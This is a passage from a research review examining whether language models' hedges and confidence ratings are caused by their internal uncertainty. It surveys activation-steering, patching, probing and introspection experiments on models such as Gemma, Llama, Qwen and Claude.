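These studies provide little evidence on whether spontaneous hedges follow internal confidence. Yona and colleagues' models produced no hedges when given a plain prompt, Liu and Cohan instructed their models to hedge, Zhang and colleagues requested ratings, and Kirchhof and colleagues asked for summaries. Sadi and colleagues did collect spontaneous hedges, but compared them with errors, not with whether the models gave the same answer when asked again. Asking each of their questions another twenty times would show whether a model is more likely to change an answer when it had written "I think" unprompted.

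## Whether internal confidence causes what the model says

Even if a model hedged mainly when its repeated answers disagreed, something other than its uncertainty might cause the hedges. For example, a town's obscurity could make the model give different dates when asked repeatedly about the town, and could separately lead it to write "probably".

If a probe can read a model's confidence from its activations, the information is there, but it may have no influence on what the model writes. To find out, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the wording changes too.

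### Ways to change a model's activations

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and every token has its own activations in each layer. A mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, but never the reverse. Researchers can change one token's activations in one layer, let the model continue, and compare the output with that of an unaltered run.

The simplest alteration is steering, which pushes the model's activations in a chosen direction. Kumaran and colleagues used it to make Gemma 3 27B decline more or fewer questions. Steering shows that a direction in the activations can affect the output, but a strong push may have effects that never occur in normal use.

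In patching, researchers disrupt the input, for example by replacing an answer with meaningless averages, and then restore the activations from the model's original run at a single point. If the original output returns, that point held enough information to produce it. In ablation, researchers replace the activations at one point with an average over many questions and leave everything else intact. If the output changes, the model was relying on what that point held. Researchers can also swap activations between two questions.

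Attention blocking tests the route that information takes through the model. Researchers prevent one position from reading another and check whether the output changes.

### A confidence signal that forms after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) used all of these methods to study how Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence. The prompt contained a trivia question and the model's earlier answer, followed by a newline and instructions to choose a confidence category such as "Almost certain". It ended with a colon, after which the model wrote its rating. The ratings were reasonably good, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

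The model might work out its confidence only at the final colon, by looking back at the question and answer, or it might form a confidence signal as soon as the answer is complete and retrieve it later. Activations at the newline after the answer can show which, because they can't depend on the rating instructions, which come later in the text. If changing those activations changes the rating, the model must have formed the signal before it was asked for a rating.

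Steering at the newline raised and lowered the ratings, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also worked, but most strongly in layers 30 to 35, as expected if the signal passes from the newline to the colon. Steering at the token just after the newline had no effect, although a probe could read confidence from that token too. A researcher with only the probe might have concluded that the model used the information there.

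In the patching test, the researchers replaced the tokens of answers the model had rated highly with averages, and the ratings fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations at the newline recovered part of the confidence, most strongly at layer 25. Ablating the newline in otherwise normal runs partly disrupted the ratings.

The swap experiment tested whether the newline held only the content of the answer, from which a later layer worked out a rating. Suppose the model is confident about a capital city and unsure about a town. The researchers would take the newline's activations from the question about the town and insert them into the question about the capital, without changing the text of either. Swaps of this kind lowered the model's rating, and swaps in the other direction raised it. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had a smaller effect. The newline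 therefore passed on, at least partly, a level of confidence that could apply to a different answer.

The results from blocking attention were less clear at first. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed the first token of the rating about 10% of the time, no more than in a control condition, so the model was not computing confidence from scratch at the colon. But blocking attention from the colon to the newline made no difference either. More than a hundred tokens separated the two, and the researchers suspected that some of these were relaying the signal. With a much shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, blocking attention to the newline changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking attention from the newline to the answer changed about 20%, in earlier layers.

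About four in five ratings stayed the same in these tests, so the model probably has other ways of producing a rating. Kumaran and colleagues describe retrieval from the newline as the main way but not the only one. They found that the position after the answer played the same special role in Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from mathematics and MMLU, and in most of their tests of Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

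All of these results concern requested confidence. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to check that none of the answers contained words like "maybe" or "probably", so that the steering directions couldn't pick up hedged language. As a result, the experiments didn't test whether the signal leads to hedges. A signal that forms after the answer would come too late to produce the "probably" in "It was probably founded in 1586", because that word comes before the date. It could at most influence a hedge that follows the date, as in "1586, though I'm not certain".

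### First-order and second-order confidence

Neuroscientists distinguish two accounts of how confidence arises. On a first-order account, confidence comes directly from the evidence that produced the choice. For a language model, this would mean that the probabilities that led it to write "1586" also determine its confidence rating. On a second-order account, a separate process evaluates the answer and may draw on other cues. Only a second-order process can detect that an answer is wrong just after the model has given it, because a first-order process has no evidence except what favoured that answer.

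Kumaran and colleagues argue that Gemma's ratings are second-order. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in the ratings, while activations at the newline explained 38%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because it sets six measures against thousands of activation values. Token probability also depends on an answer's length and wording, so it might match the ratings poorly even if both reflected the same evidence.

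The interventions are more convincing. The model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token from its activations at the colon just before the answer. On a first-order account, changing those activations should change the rating. But steering, patching and ablating them had no more effect than the same interventions at the control position.

This suggests the rating comes from a separate step, but that step need not use better information. In this experiment, the answers' average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the ratings did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71). The later step may reevaluate much the same evidence, along with cues that affect the rating without making it more accurate.

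### Confidence and the decision to stand by an answer

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests what some of those other cues might be. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. They then saw their answers again and had to decide whether to show each one to a fictitious user or withdraw it and say "I don't know". They had not been told about this choice when they gave their ratings.

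The ratings predicted the choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the AUROC averaged 0.16 higher for the choice. Token probability, adjusted to match accuracy on other questions, predicted both about equally well. The pattern for ratings also held in the four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.

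This gap could arise even if the ratings were perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model rates its confidence at 0.6 for half of its answers and 0.8 for the rest, is right exactly that often, and stands by only the answers rated 0.8. Its ratings predict its choices with an AUROC of 1, because the choices depend only on the ratings. They predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.62, because some answers rated 0.8 are wrong and many rated 0.6 are right.

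Kumaran recognized this problem and tried to correct for it. In the four models without reasoning, he subtracted from the category ratings the part that token probability could predict. The remainder predicted whether the model would stand by its answer (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether the answer was right (0.49). When he instead subtracted from token probability the part that the ratings could predict, the remainder predicted both (0.63 and 0.69). He concluded that part of the ratings reflects readiness to commit to an answer and has little to do with whether the answer is right.

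That conclusion depends on what kind of error the ratings contain. If a model estimated correctness well but reported its estimates with random error, that error would predict neither the model's choice nor whether its answer was correct, as Kumaran says. But the estimate itself might be wrong. A model that had learned a wrong date from a popular website might rate it at 95 and keep it as its answer. The excess confidence would then predict the model's choice but not whether the date was correct, even though the rating accurately reported the model's estimate.

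Kumaran also probed the activations of Gemma 4 31B just after it answered, before it saw the prompt that let it choose whether to stand by its answer. A probe predicted that choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for whether the answer was right reached only about 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53, respectively. Most of the information about the later choice therefore appeared once the model had an answer to evaluate.

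To test for a causal effect, Kumaran took the direction that separated high ratings from low ones and removed the part it shared with the direction for token probability. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it withdraw more answers. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already withdrew few answers. Steering along the part specific to token probability also changed the model's choices, so both kinds of confidence seem to affect them. Kumaran didn't run this test on Gemma 3, where the two directions were too similar to separate cleanly.

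### Whether readiness to commit is a credence

Readiness to commit would be very close to a credence if a credence were just a summary of someone's choices. The state in Gemma 4 may also count as a credence in Keeling and Street's stronger sense, an internal state that helps cause behaviour, because it forms before the choice and steering along a related direction changes what the model does.

However, readiness to commit depends on how bad a mistake would be, whereas credence doesn't. A doctor who is 90% sure of a diagnosis may wait for test results, while a quiz contestant who is 40% sure will answer anyway. In one of Kumaran's checks, the models withdrew fewer answers when he removed a cautionary sentence from the prompt. The state that formed just after the answer can't have included that sentence's effect, because the sentence came later. But it could include a general habit of caution,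 such as a tendency to withdraw answers about medicine however likely they are to be right.

The probe's signal may also reflect a decision already made rather than a level of confidence. Confidence comes in degrees, but Gemma 4's activations fell into two fairly distinct groups along the probe's direction. The smaller group made up 15.7% of answers, close to the 15.3% that the model later withdrew. However, a probe trained to separate two groups may make them look more distinct than they are.

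Researchers could test whether the model's state after it answers is a credence or a readiness to commit by stating a penalty for wrong answers before the question and varying its size. A credence should stay the same as the penalty rises, even as the model withdraws more answers, whereas a readiness to commit should shift with the penalty. Evidence about the town's date should change the state in either case.

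A user who sees "90%" beside a founding date takes it as the chance that the date is correct. If the figure partly reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer, it also predicts whether the model will keep its answer, which is useful to know but is not what the user asked.

### Steering hedges directly

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies hedges more directly than the other experiments on activations do. The researchers told three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions in one sentence and to hedge if uncertain. A larger model then scored how uncertain each answer sounded. For each layer, the researchers took the activations at the end of the question and subtracted the average for the most certain-sounding answers from the average for the least certain-sounding ones. The difference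 is a direction for what they call verbal uncertainty.

Adding this direction to the activations made the answers sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. Directions from different sets of questions were similar, and a direction from TriviaQA also worked on two other sets. The effect was weaker in Qwen2.5 7B than in the other two models. Language models had done the scoring both before and after steering, so the researchers also tested a direction derived without model scores. That direction, which came from comparing answers with a list of typical expressions of doubt, also worked.

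The direction may have more to do with refusing than with hedging. Under the scoring instructions, a refusal got the maximum uncertainty of 1, but a sentence with "I'm not really sure about this" and "may be" got only 0.4, so the answers scored as most uncertain were probably mostly refusals. The direction that separates "I don't know" from "1586" may differ from the one that separates "probably 1586" from "1586".

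The researchers also compared how uncertain the answers sounded with semantic entropy, which they used to measure how much ten sampled answers varied in meaning. The average correlation was about 0.3 for each of the three small models and 0.60 for Llama 3.1 70B. Refusals account for some of the mismatch. A model that replies "I don't know" every time sounds very uncertain but has an entropy of zero, because all its replies mean the same thing. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43% of PopQA questions, and the correlation there was only 0.05. On TriviaQA, where it refused 5%, the correlation was 0.59.

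Ji and colleagues then used the direction to make the models' wording match their uncertainty. When a detector flagged an answer as a likely error, they steered the model towards more uncertain wording, in proportion to the gap between its entropy and how uncertain it sounded. Before steering, the models almost never hedged while still giving an answer, so all their wrong answers counted as confident. The table gives averages over three sets of questions, as percentages of all questions.

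| Model | Confidently wrong before | Confidently wrong after | Wrong but hedged after | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 | 22.3 | 3.4 | 19.1 | 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 | 29.1 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 | 34.6 | 8.5 | 16.2 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 | 23.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 10.1 |

In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, only about a third of the drop in confident errors comes from errors becoming hedged, and most of the rest comes from extra refusals. In the other two models, hedging accounts for more than half of the drop, so steering can produce real hedges as well as refusals.

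Some of the improvement would have happened with almost any change to the activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, pushing them in random directions cut confident errors on TriviaQA from 23.3% to 20.1%, nearly as much as the chosen direction did (to 19.0%). The chosen direction did much better than random directions on the other two datasets. On PopQA, for example, it cut confident errors from 33.7% to 21.6%, while random directions cut them to 28.8%.

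The experiment shows that something in the activations controls how uncertain an answer sounds, but not that the model's own uncertainty normally affects it. Ji and colleagues estimated the uncertainty themselves and decided how strongly to steer, whereas a faithful model would match its wording to its uncertainty on its own.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) suggests why models may fail to make this connection. The study covered Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5 7B, a probe on activations from before the model answered predicted how often the model would get a question right in 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when the researchers asked whether it could solve a problem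 but told it not to try.

The two probes relied on almost perpendicular directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has good information about its accuracy but fails to use it when stating its confidence.

The geometry alone is weak support for this, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Perpendicular directions can also carry related information, since a model's activations may tend to move along both at once. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity, in case a single pair missed shared structure, and found that the sets overlapped about as little as random ones would. The accuracy probe may also mostly detect hard types of problem, in which case the model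 might have no estimate of its own accuracy to report.

Steering Llama 3.1 8B along a direction for stated confidence changed its average confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 86% with a strong push upwards, and to 18% with a strong push downwards. The researchers found this direction using prompts that told the model to be more or less confident, so it may partly represent following an instruction to sound sure.

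Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer each rating. Mistral's ECE on mathematics fell from 0.35 to 0.03, and Qwen's fell from 0.36 to 0.11. As in the study by Ji and colleagues, the improvement came from a connection the researchers had added.

Miao and Ungar also report that asking a model to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same response made the directions for confidence and accuracy point in largely opposite ways. Their cosine similarity reached −0.63, compared with +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. They call this reasoning contamination. But the prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. If reasoning caused this, the model must have already represented that it would have to reason, or already begun the computation.

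Their results don't necessarily conflict with the signal found in Gemma 3. Miao and Ungar's models rated their confidence without answering, so they had no answer to evaluate. A model might be poor at predicting whether it can solve a problem but better at judging whether a particular answer fits.

### Circuits that inflate confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that tend to make confidence ratings too high. They had Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they made a second version of the conversation in which the model appeared to have answered correctly. They selected the cases where this change sharply lowered the model's confidence, and traced which connections in the network accounted for the drop.

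Keeping only about 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections in the network reproduced at least 70% of the effect. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high ratings over low ones. Steering ten components reduced ECE on PopQA from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama. Part of this improvement came from lowering ratings overall, since the researchers subtracted the same direction for every answer.

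The researchers tested what the circuit was responding to by replacing the model's answers. In one example, Qwen had said that Henry Feilden, a politician, was an architect. They replaced "architect" with the right answer, another wrong occupation ("priest") or something irrelevant ("board game"). Right answers reduced the preference for high ratings by an average of 8.5 points on the researchers' scale, although one would expect them to make the model more confident. Wrong answers reduced it by an average of 7.7 points and irrelevant ones by 8.7. The circuit therefore responded to whether the answer was the model's own, and hardly at all to whether it was true.

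Zhao and colleagues infer that the model is confident in what it said rather than in what is true. A sincere but mistaken belief would produce some of the same results. Someone who believed that Feilden was an architect would also lose confidence on seeing "politician" instead of "architect". But she would presumably find "politician" much more likely than "board game", and the circuit responded almost identically to both. The researchers had chosen cases where the right answer caused a sharp fall, though, which may have left little room for "board game" to cause a larger one.

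### Ignorance that doesn't make the answer vaguer

A speaker who doesn't know what year a town was founded can avoid a false claim without a hedge like "probably" by being less specific, for example by saying "a few centuries ago". *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) tested whether models do this. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs but don't say what they lack evidence for.

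The researchers gave Pythia models sentences to complete, such as "Allan Peiper was born in". In some, they replaced the real person or company with an invented one. A sample check of Pythia's training text confirmed that the invented names rarely appeared there. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, a probe distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9. Another probe predicted whether the model was about to give a specific answer, such as "Victoria", or a general one, such as "a region in Australia".

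The models nonetheless gave mostly specific answers, even for people who didn't exist. The larger models assigned a higher probability to a specific wrong answer than to a general correct one, while the smaller models assigned a higher probability to the general answer.

Internal information seems not to affect what the model says here, but this may be because Pythia models have had no training as assistants and only continue text. In most documents, "was born in" comes before the name of a place, whoever the person is, so a specific completion is a reasonable prediction. Srinivas and colleagues also used probes without altering the activations, so they can't say whether a stronger signal of ignorance would have made the answers vaguer. Their results also don't show whether the same gap exists in a chatbot.

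### The untested link to spontaneous hedges

In the models tested so far, changing an internal signal that forms after the answer changes the confidence rating a model gives when asked, and pushing activations along a certain direction makes a model hedge or refuse more often. For uncertainty to cause a spontaneous "probably", it would have to move the model's activations along such a direction without a researcher measuring it and steering the model. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

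A hedge that comes before an answer can depend only on what the model has computed by then. Results for Gemma 4 suggest that this is less than it has computed after answering, since its later choice was much harder to predict from activations at the end of the question. If this also applies to hedges, those after an answer ("1586, I think") should match the model's confidence better than those before it ("probably 1586"). Researchers could test this without looking inside the model by comparing both kinds of hedge with sampling consistency.

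A direct test could adapt the fictional-town experiment described earlier. Researchers would train one model on documents about two towns, one with a consistent founding date and the other with conflicting dates. They would then ask when each town was founded, without mentioning uncertainty, and measure the probability the model assigns to "probably" after "It was". Spontaneous hedges are rare, but by reading the probability directly, researchers could detect a rise from 1% to 3%, for example, even if the model almost never wrote the word.

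They would then move activations from the question about the second town into the question about the first, at a point before the hedge. Swaps between two towns with consistent dates would serve as a control, because a swap can also carry over the town's identity. The researchers could sample the model's answers again to check that the swap had made it less sure of the date. They could also test how hard they had to steer the model to change its answer, which *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) proposes as a measure of uncertainty.

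If "probably" became more likely only when the activations came from the town with conflicting dates, the model's uncertainty would be influencing its wording, as the expression view requires. If the swap made the model less sure of the date but "probably" became no more likely, its spontaneous hedges would depend on something else, at least for questions of this kind.

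## Whether language models have introspective access to their uncertainty

In Gemma 3, a signal that forms after the model answers helps cause the confidence rating it later gives. Whether this counts as introspection depends on the definition. Some researchers require only a causal link between a state and the model's report of it, while others require the model to represent its own states.

### Three definitions

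In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan require only a causal link between a model's internal state and its report of that state. They apply this definition to two conversations with Gemini models. In one, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and said its creative process included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini couldn't have done that, and they conclude that it was imitating human writers. In the other, Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and judged from it whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote something bizarre about stampeding hordes and answered "high". They count this as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer.

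They suggest that a model could judge its uncertainty in a similar way, by answering a question several times out of the user's view and comparing the answers. If six of ten answers were 1586 and the model then wrote "probably 1586", it would have introspected by their definition. It would not have done so by the stricter definition of Song and colleagues, because anyone with access to the model could have collected the same ten answers using the same amount of computation.

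Singh and colleagues think introspection requires both an advantage over outsiders and second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess". A report doesn't qualify just because it depends on the model's activations, since everything a model does depends on them, including tasks that aren't considered introspective, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow large enough. Its reports could be accurate and caused by the right state, but the rule wouldn't monitor anything. A confidence rating could work the same way, with a strong signal producing "95%" and a weak one "60%".

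Singh and colleagues accept that other accounts of self-knowledge require less, including the one on which people learn what they believe by thinking about the world, and they don't aim their criticism at those accounts. For someone deciding whether to look up a founding date, it is enough that the model's uncertainty affects its hedge, even if the model has no second-order representations. The hedge is more valuable if an outsider couldn't have guessed it.

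### Judging one's own temperature

Song and colleagues repeated the temperature test with four GPT and Gemini models. They asked the models to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2. Some prompts asked for a "factual" sentence, some for a "crazy" one, and some didn't specify. All four models nearly always judged their temperature to be high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature.

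Next, each model judged the temperature at which it or another model had written a sentence. The researchers used only sentences written at a temperature of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5, to make the difference as clear as possible. The models still did no better than chance, and were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

The model has private evidence of its sampling temperature, even though the sampling program applies temperature outside the network. At a high temperature, the program often draws tokens to which the model assigned low probability, and the model's earlier activations may still contain traces of the tokens it had rated more likely. A model that could use those traces should have done better than an outsider. Perhaps these models couldn't use them, or perhaps they had never learned how drawing improbable tokens relates to temperature.

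### Grammar and sentence probabilities

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested whether models have introspective access to something closer to confidence, the probability they give to a sentence. They used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, and pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which was grammatical. For each pair, they measured how much more probability a model gave one sentence than the other. They then asked the model questions such as which was the better English sentence, and measured how strongly it favoured each answer.

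If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match another model's. But this could also happen without introspection, because every model resembles itself more than it resembles other models. The researchers therefore included copies of one model trained from different random starting values, and adjusted for how similar any two models' probabilities were.

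They found no advantage for a model's own probabilities. On the 294 pairs that had caused some disagreement, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word for a passage, had the same result.

The models' answers were mostly right, so they had understood the questions. But "Which is the better English sentence?" is a question about English. A model can answer it from what it has read about grammar, and nothing in the question requires it to use its own probabilities. The result shows that a model's stated judgments about grammar can differ from those implied by its probabilities, but not that the model attempted introspection and failed.

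*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this experiment to support the claim that a model that writes "I am uncertain about this answer" may only be repeating how people express uncertainty. The claim may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The probability a model assigns to a sentence is not its confidence that the sentence is true, and the researchers measured neither doubts about facts nor hedges.

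### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found that models predicted their own responses better than other models did. The researchers trained models on 30,000 questions about their own hypothetical responses. For example, a model read the start of a sentence and had to name the second character of its continuation without first writing the continuation. The researchers also trained a different model on the same facts about the first one. The table shows how often two of the models were right on types of task not seen in training.

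| Predictor | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% as it was given more data.

The test most relevant to uncertainty is whether a model can predict the spread of its own answers. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter of its answer is "a" 70% of the time, so if asked only for that letter, it should answer "a" at the same rate. Binder and colleagues compared the two sets of frequencies for Llama. The average mismatch was 23.0 before training, 8.7 after training on its own responses, and 21.3 after training on another model's. The training used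 only the most likely response to each question, so it contained no information about these frequencies.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates its own response internally and then picks out the letter. If so, it could match the frequencies without representing how uncertain it is. Activations that supported "cat", "bear" and "bat" in certain proportions would lead to "a" and "e" in the right proportions. This is close to the expression view, because the uncertainty affects the output although the model doesn't describe it.

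The advantage has limits. The trained models couldn't predict features of long responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether hints or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway their answers. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o's predictions of Llama. This matters for hedges because whether a model would abandon an answer when challenged seems closely related to how confident it is.

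Song and colleagues object that the outsider in these experiments was a quite different model, and that a near-copy might have predicted just as well. One of Binder's experiments partly addresses this by showing that GPT-4o had not merely memorized facts about its earlier behavior. After further training changed how GPT-4o responded, its predictions matched its new responses 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7%, although nobody had trained it to predict the new ones.

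*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes a similar test, in which models predicted whether their own and each other's answers were right. Qwen2.5 72B predicted the correctness of Llama 3 70B's answers to MMLU questions better than Llama did. On its own this is weak evidence against introspection, because Qwen may have known more of the correct answers. But the models also showed little sign of self-knowledge in a fairer comparison, where they saw only the question and not the answer.

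### Detecting a change to one's own activations

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, created new states in Claude models instead of looking for ones they already had. He told the models that a researcher might inject thoughts into their processing, and asked whether they noticed any. On some trials he added a direction that represented a concept, such as "dust" or "poetry", to the model's activations. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models reported one.

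Lindsey sets stricter criteria for introspection than Comşa and Shanahan do. A model's report must be accurate and depend on the state it describes, and the model can't have worked it out by reading its own output. He therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before it mentioned the injected concept. The report must also draw on a representation of the state, rather than translate the state directly into words. If a researcher pushes a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about, it may answer "I am thinking about love" only because of the push. Asking whether a concept has been injected helps to rule this out, because a push towards "love" doesn't by itself make the model answer "yes". Lindsey regards this as only indirect evidence that the model represents its own state.

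The absence of these reports reveals little, as with many models' hedges, because even Opus 4.1 failed to detect and name about four in five concepts. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had detected the concept. Models that can report a state when asked about it specifically may therefore rarely mention it otherwise, which is a reason not to draw conclusions about spontaneous hedges from requested reports.

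In another experiment, which bears more directly on confidence, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the conversation as the model's own reply and then asked the model about it. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the model's activations from before the reply, it accepted the word as intentional. To some extent, then, the model was checking the reply against its own earlier state. Such a check would help a model rate its confidence, because it could give a low rating to an answer it had not been inclined to give. Most of the open models in the study of ownership bias showed little sign of such a check, since they were more confident in an answer merely because it appeared in their own message.

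Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They found that models often detected that something was wrong but couldn't identify the injected concept, and tended to guess common, concrete words like "apple". If models detect their own uncertainty in the same way, a model might detect that an answer is unreliable but not which part, and so hedge the wrong claim.

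Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, showed how much such reports depend on the prompt. They injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation and removed them before asking a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters about them. The model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, these rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same document made the reports less accurate.

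Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that the injections hardly affected answers to easy factual questions but raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions the model often got wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, this shift was larger than the shift on questions about injection. Part of what looks like detection may therefore be a general effect on questions the model is unsure about. This effect can't be the whole explanation, because the model could also pick out several of the nine concepts from a list.

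### What a model can tell from the prompt

Singh and colleagues examined whether models could have passed some of these tests without consulting their activations. In one kind of test, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, show the model labeled examples from each group, and ask it to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers did as well as the model when trained only on the word encodings that enter its first layer. When they created groups that no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always choosing the more common label.

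They found the same problem in a test that is closer to uncertainty. In this test, the prompt contradicts something the model has learned, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. The model has to predict which of three levels describes how strongly its activations support an answer. For the learned answer, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time, while a classifier given only the equivalents of "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 48% and 57%. A likely reason is that prompts override facts about familiar things less easily, so the names alone help predict the level. A model's apparent doubts about an obscure town could likewise be predictable from the town's name.

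Singh and colleagues raise a different objection to the injection experiments, which is that the model may be detecting only that something is odd. An accurate report does show privileged access, because a model can't predict from the prompt whether a researcher will alter its activations. To test their objection, they added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the original test, often classified these trials as injections. When Singh and colleagues added an answer option for a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

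This doesn't prove that the models lack introspection. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, a model could monitor its own states without being able to tell where they came from. The origin of a state hardly matters for hedging. A model that registered something irregular whenever its activations supported two different dates could hedge usefully, even if it also mistook strange prompts for tampering. But a general sense that something is odd is much less useful than doubt about a particular claim, because a strangely worded question about the capital of France could trigger it too.

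### When reports become accurate

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau compared the inner workings of models that describe themselves accurately and inaccurately. They trained Qwen3 32B to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictional characters. One character might care a great deal about a washing machine's noise and very little about its price. The researchers drew these preferences at random and never stated them, so the model had to learn them from examples of choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it had weighed each feature.

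The model's choices became accurate long before its reports did. After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights. The weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with the ones its choices implied. By step 3,000 these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report its preferences. The preferences had also moved to earlier layers, where the parts of the network that put them into words could perhaps use them.

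The researchers then built 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate reporter and one inaccurate one, and measured which components mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The similarity between the two sets averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, where 1 would mean that the same components mattered in the same proportions. This is evidence that accurate reports come partly from the components that produce the choices. But the two groups' scores overlap, so a low score doesn't show that a model's reports are unreliable.

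These reports are about the lasting preferences of fictional characters, so a model that says how much Gregor Samsa cares about noise may be recalling a fact about him instead of examining itself. Still, the delay shows that a state can guide a model's choices long before the model can report it accurately. Similarly, a model might decline to answer when its confidence is low and still give poor confidence ratings. The method could also be applied to hedges, by measuring whether the components that make a model's answers vary are the ones that lead it to write "probably".

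### Confidence after reasoning

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, examined whether a model reads its stated confidence from an internal state or has to write out alternative answers first and then summarize them. They tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, on 270 questions and controlled how long it reasoned before it gave an answer and a confidence percentage. If it stopped too soon, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. For comparison, they calculated semantic entropy from ten sampled answers, which used about as many tokens in total as 200 tokens of reasoning.

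| Method | Accuracy on facts | AUROC on facts | Accuracy in mathematics | AUROC in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 51% | 0.66 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence, about 200 tokens of reasoning | 53% | 0.84 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy of ten answers | 47% | 0.89 | 25% | 0.86 |

On factual questions, reasoning barely improved the answers but made the confidence ratings much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no directly accessible estimate of its uncertainty and has to produce one by exploring alternatives in writing.

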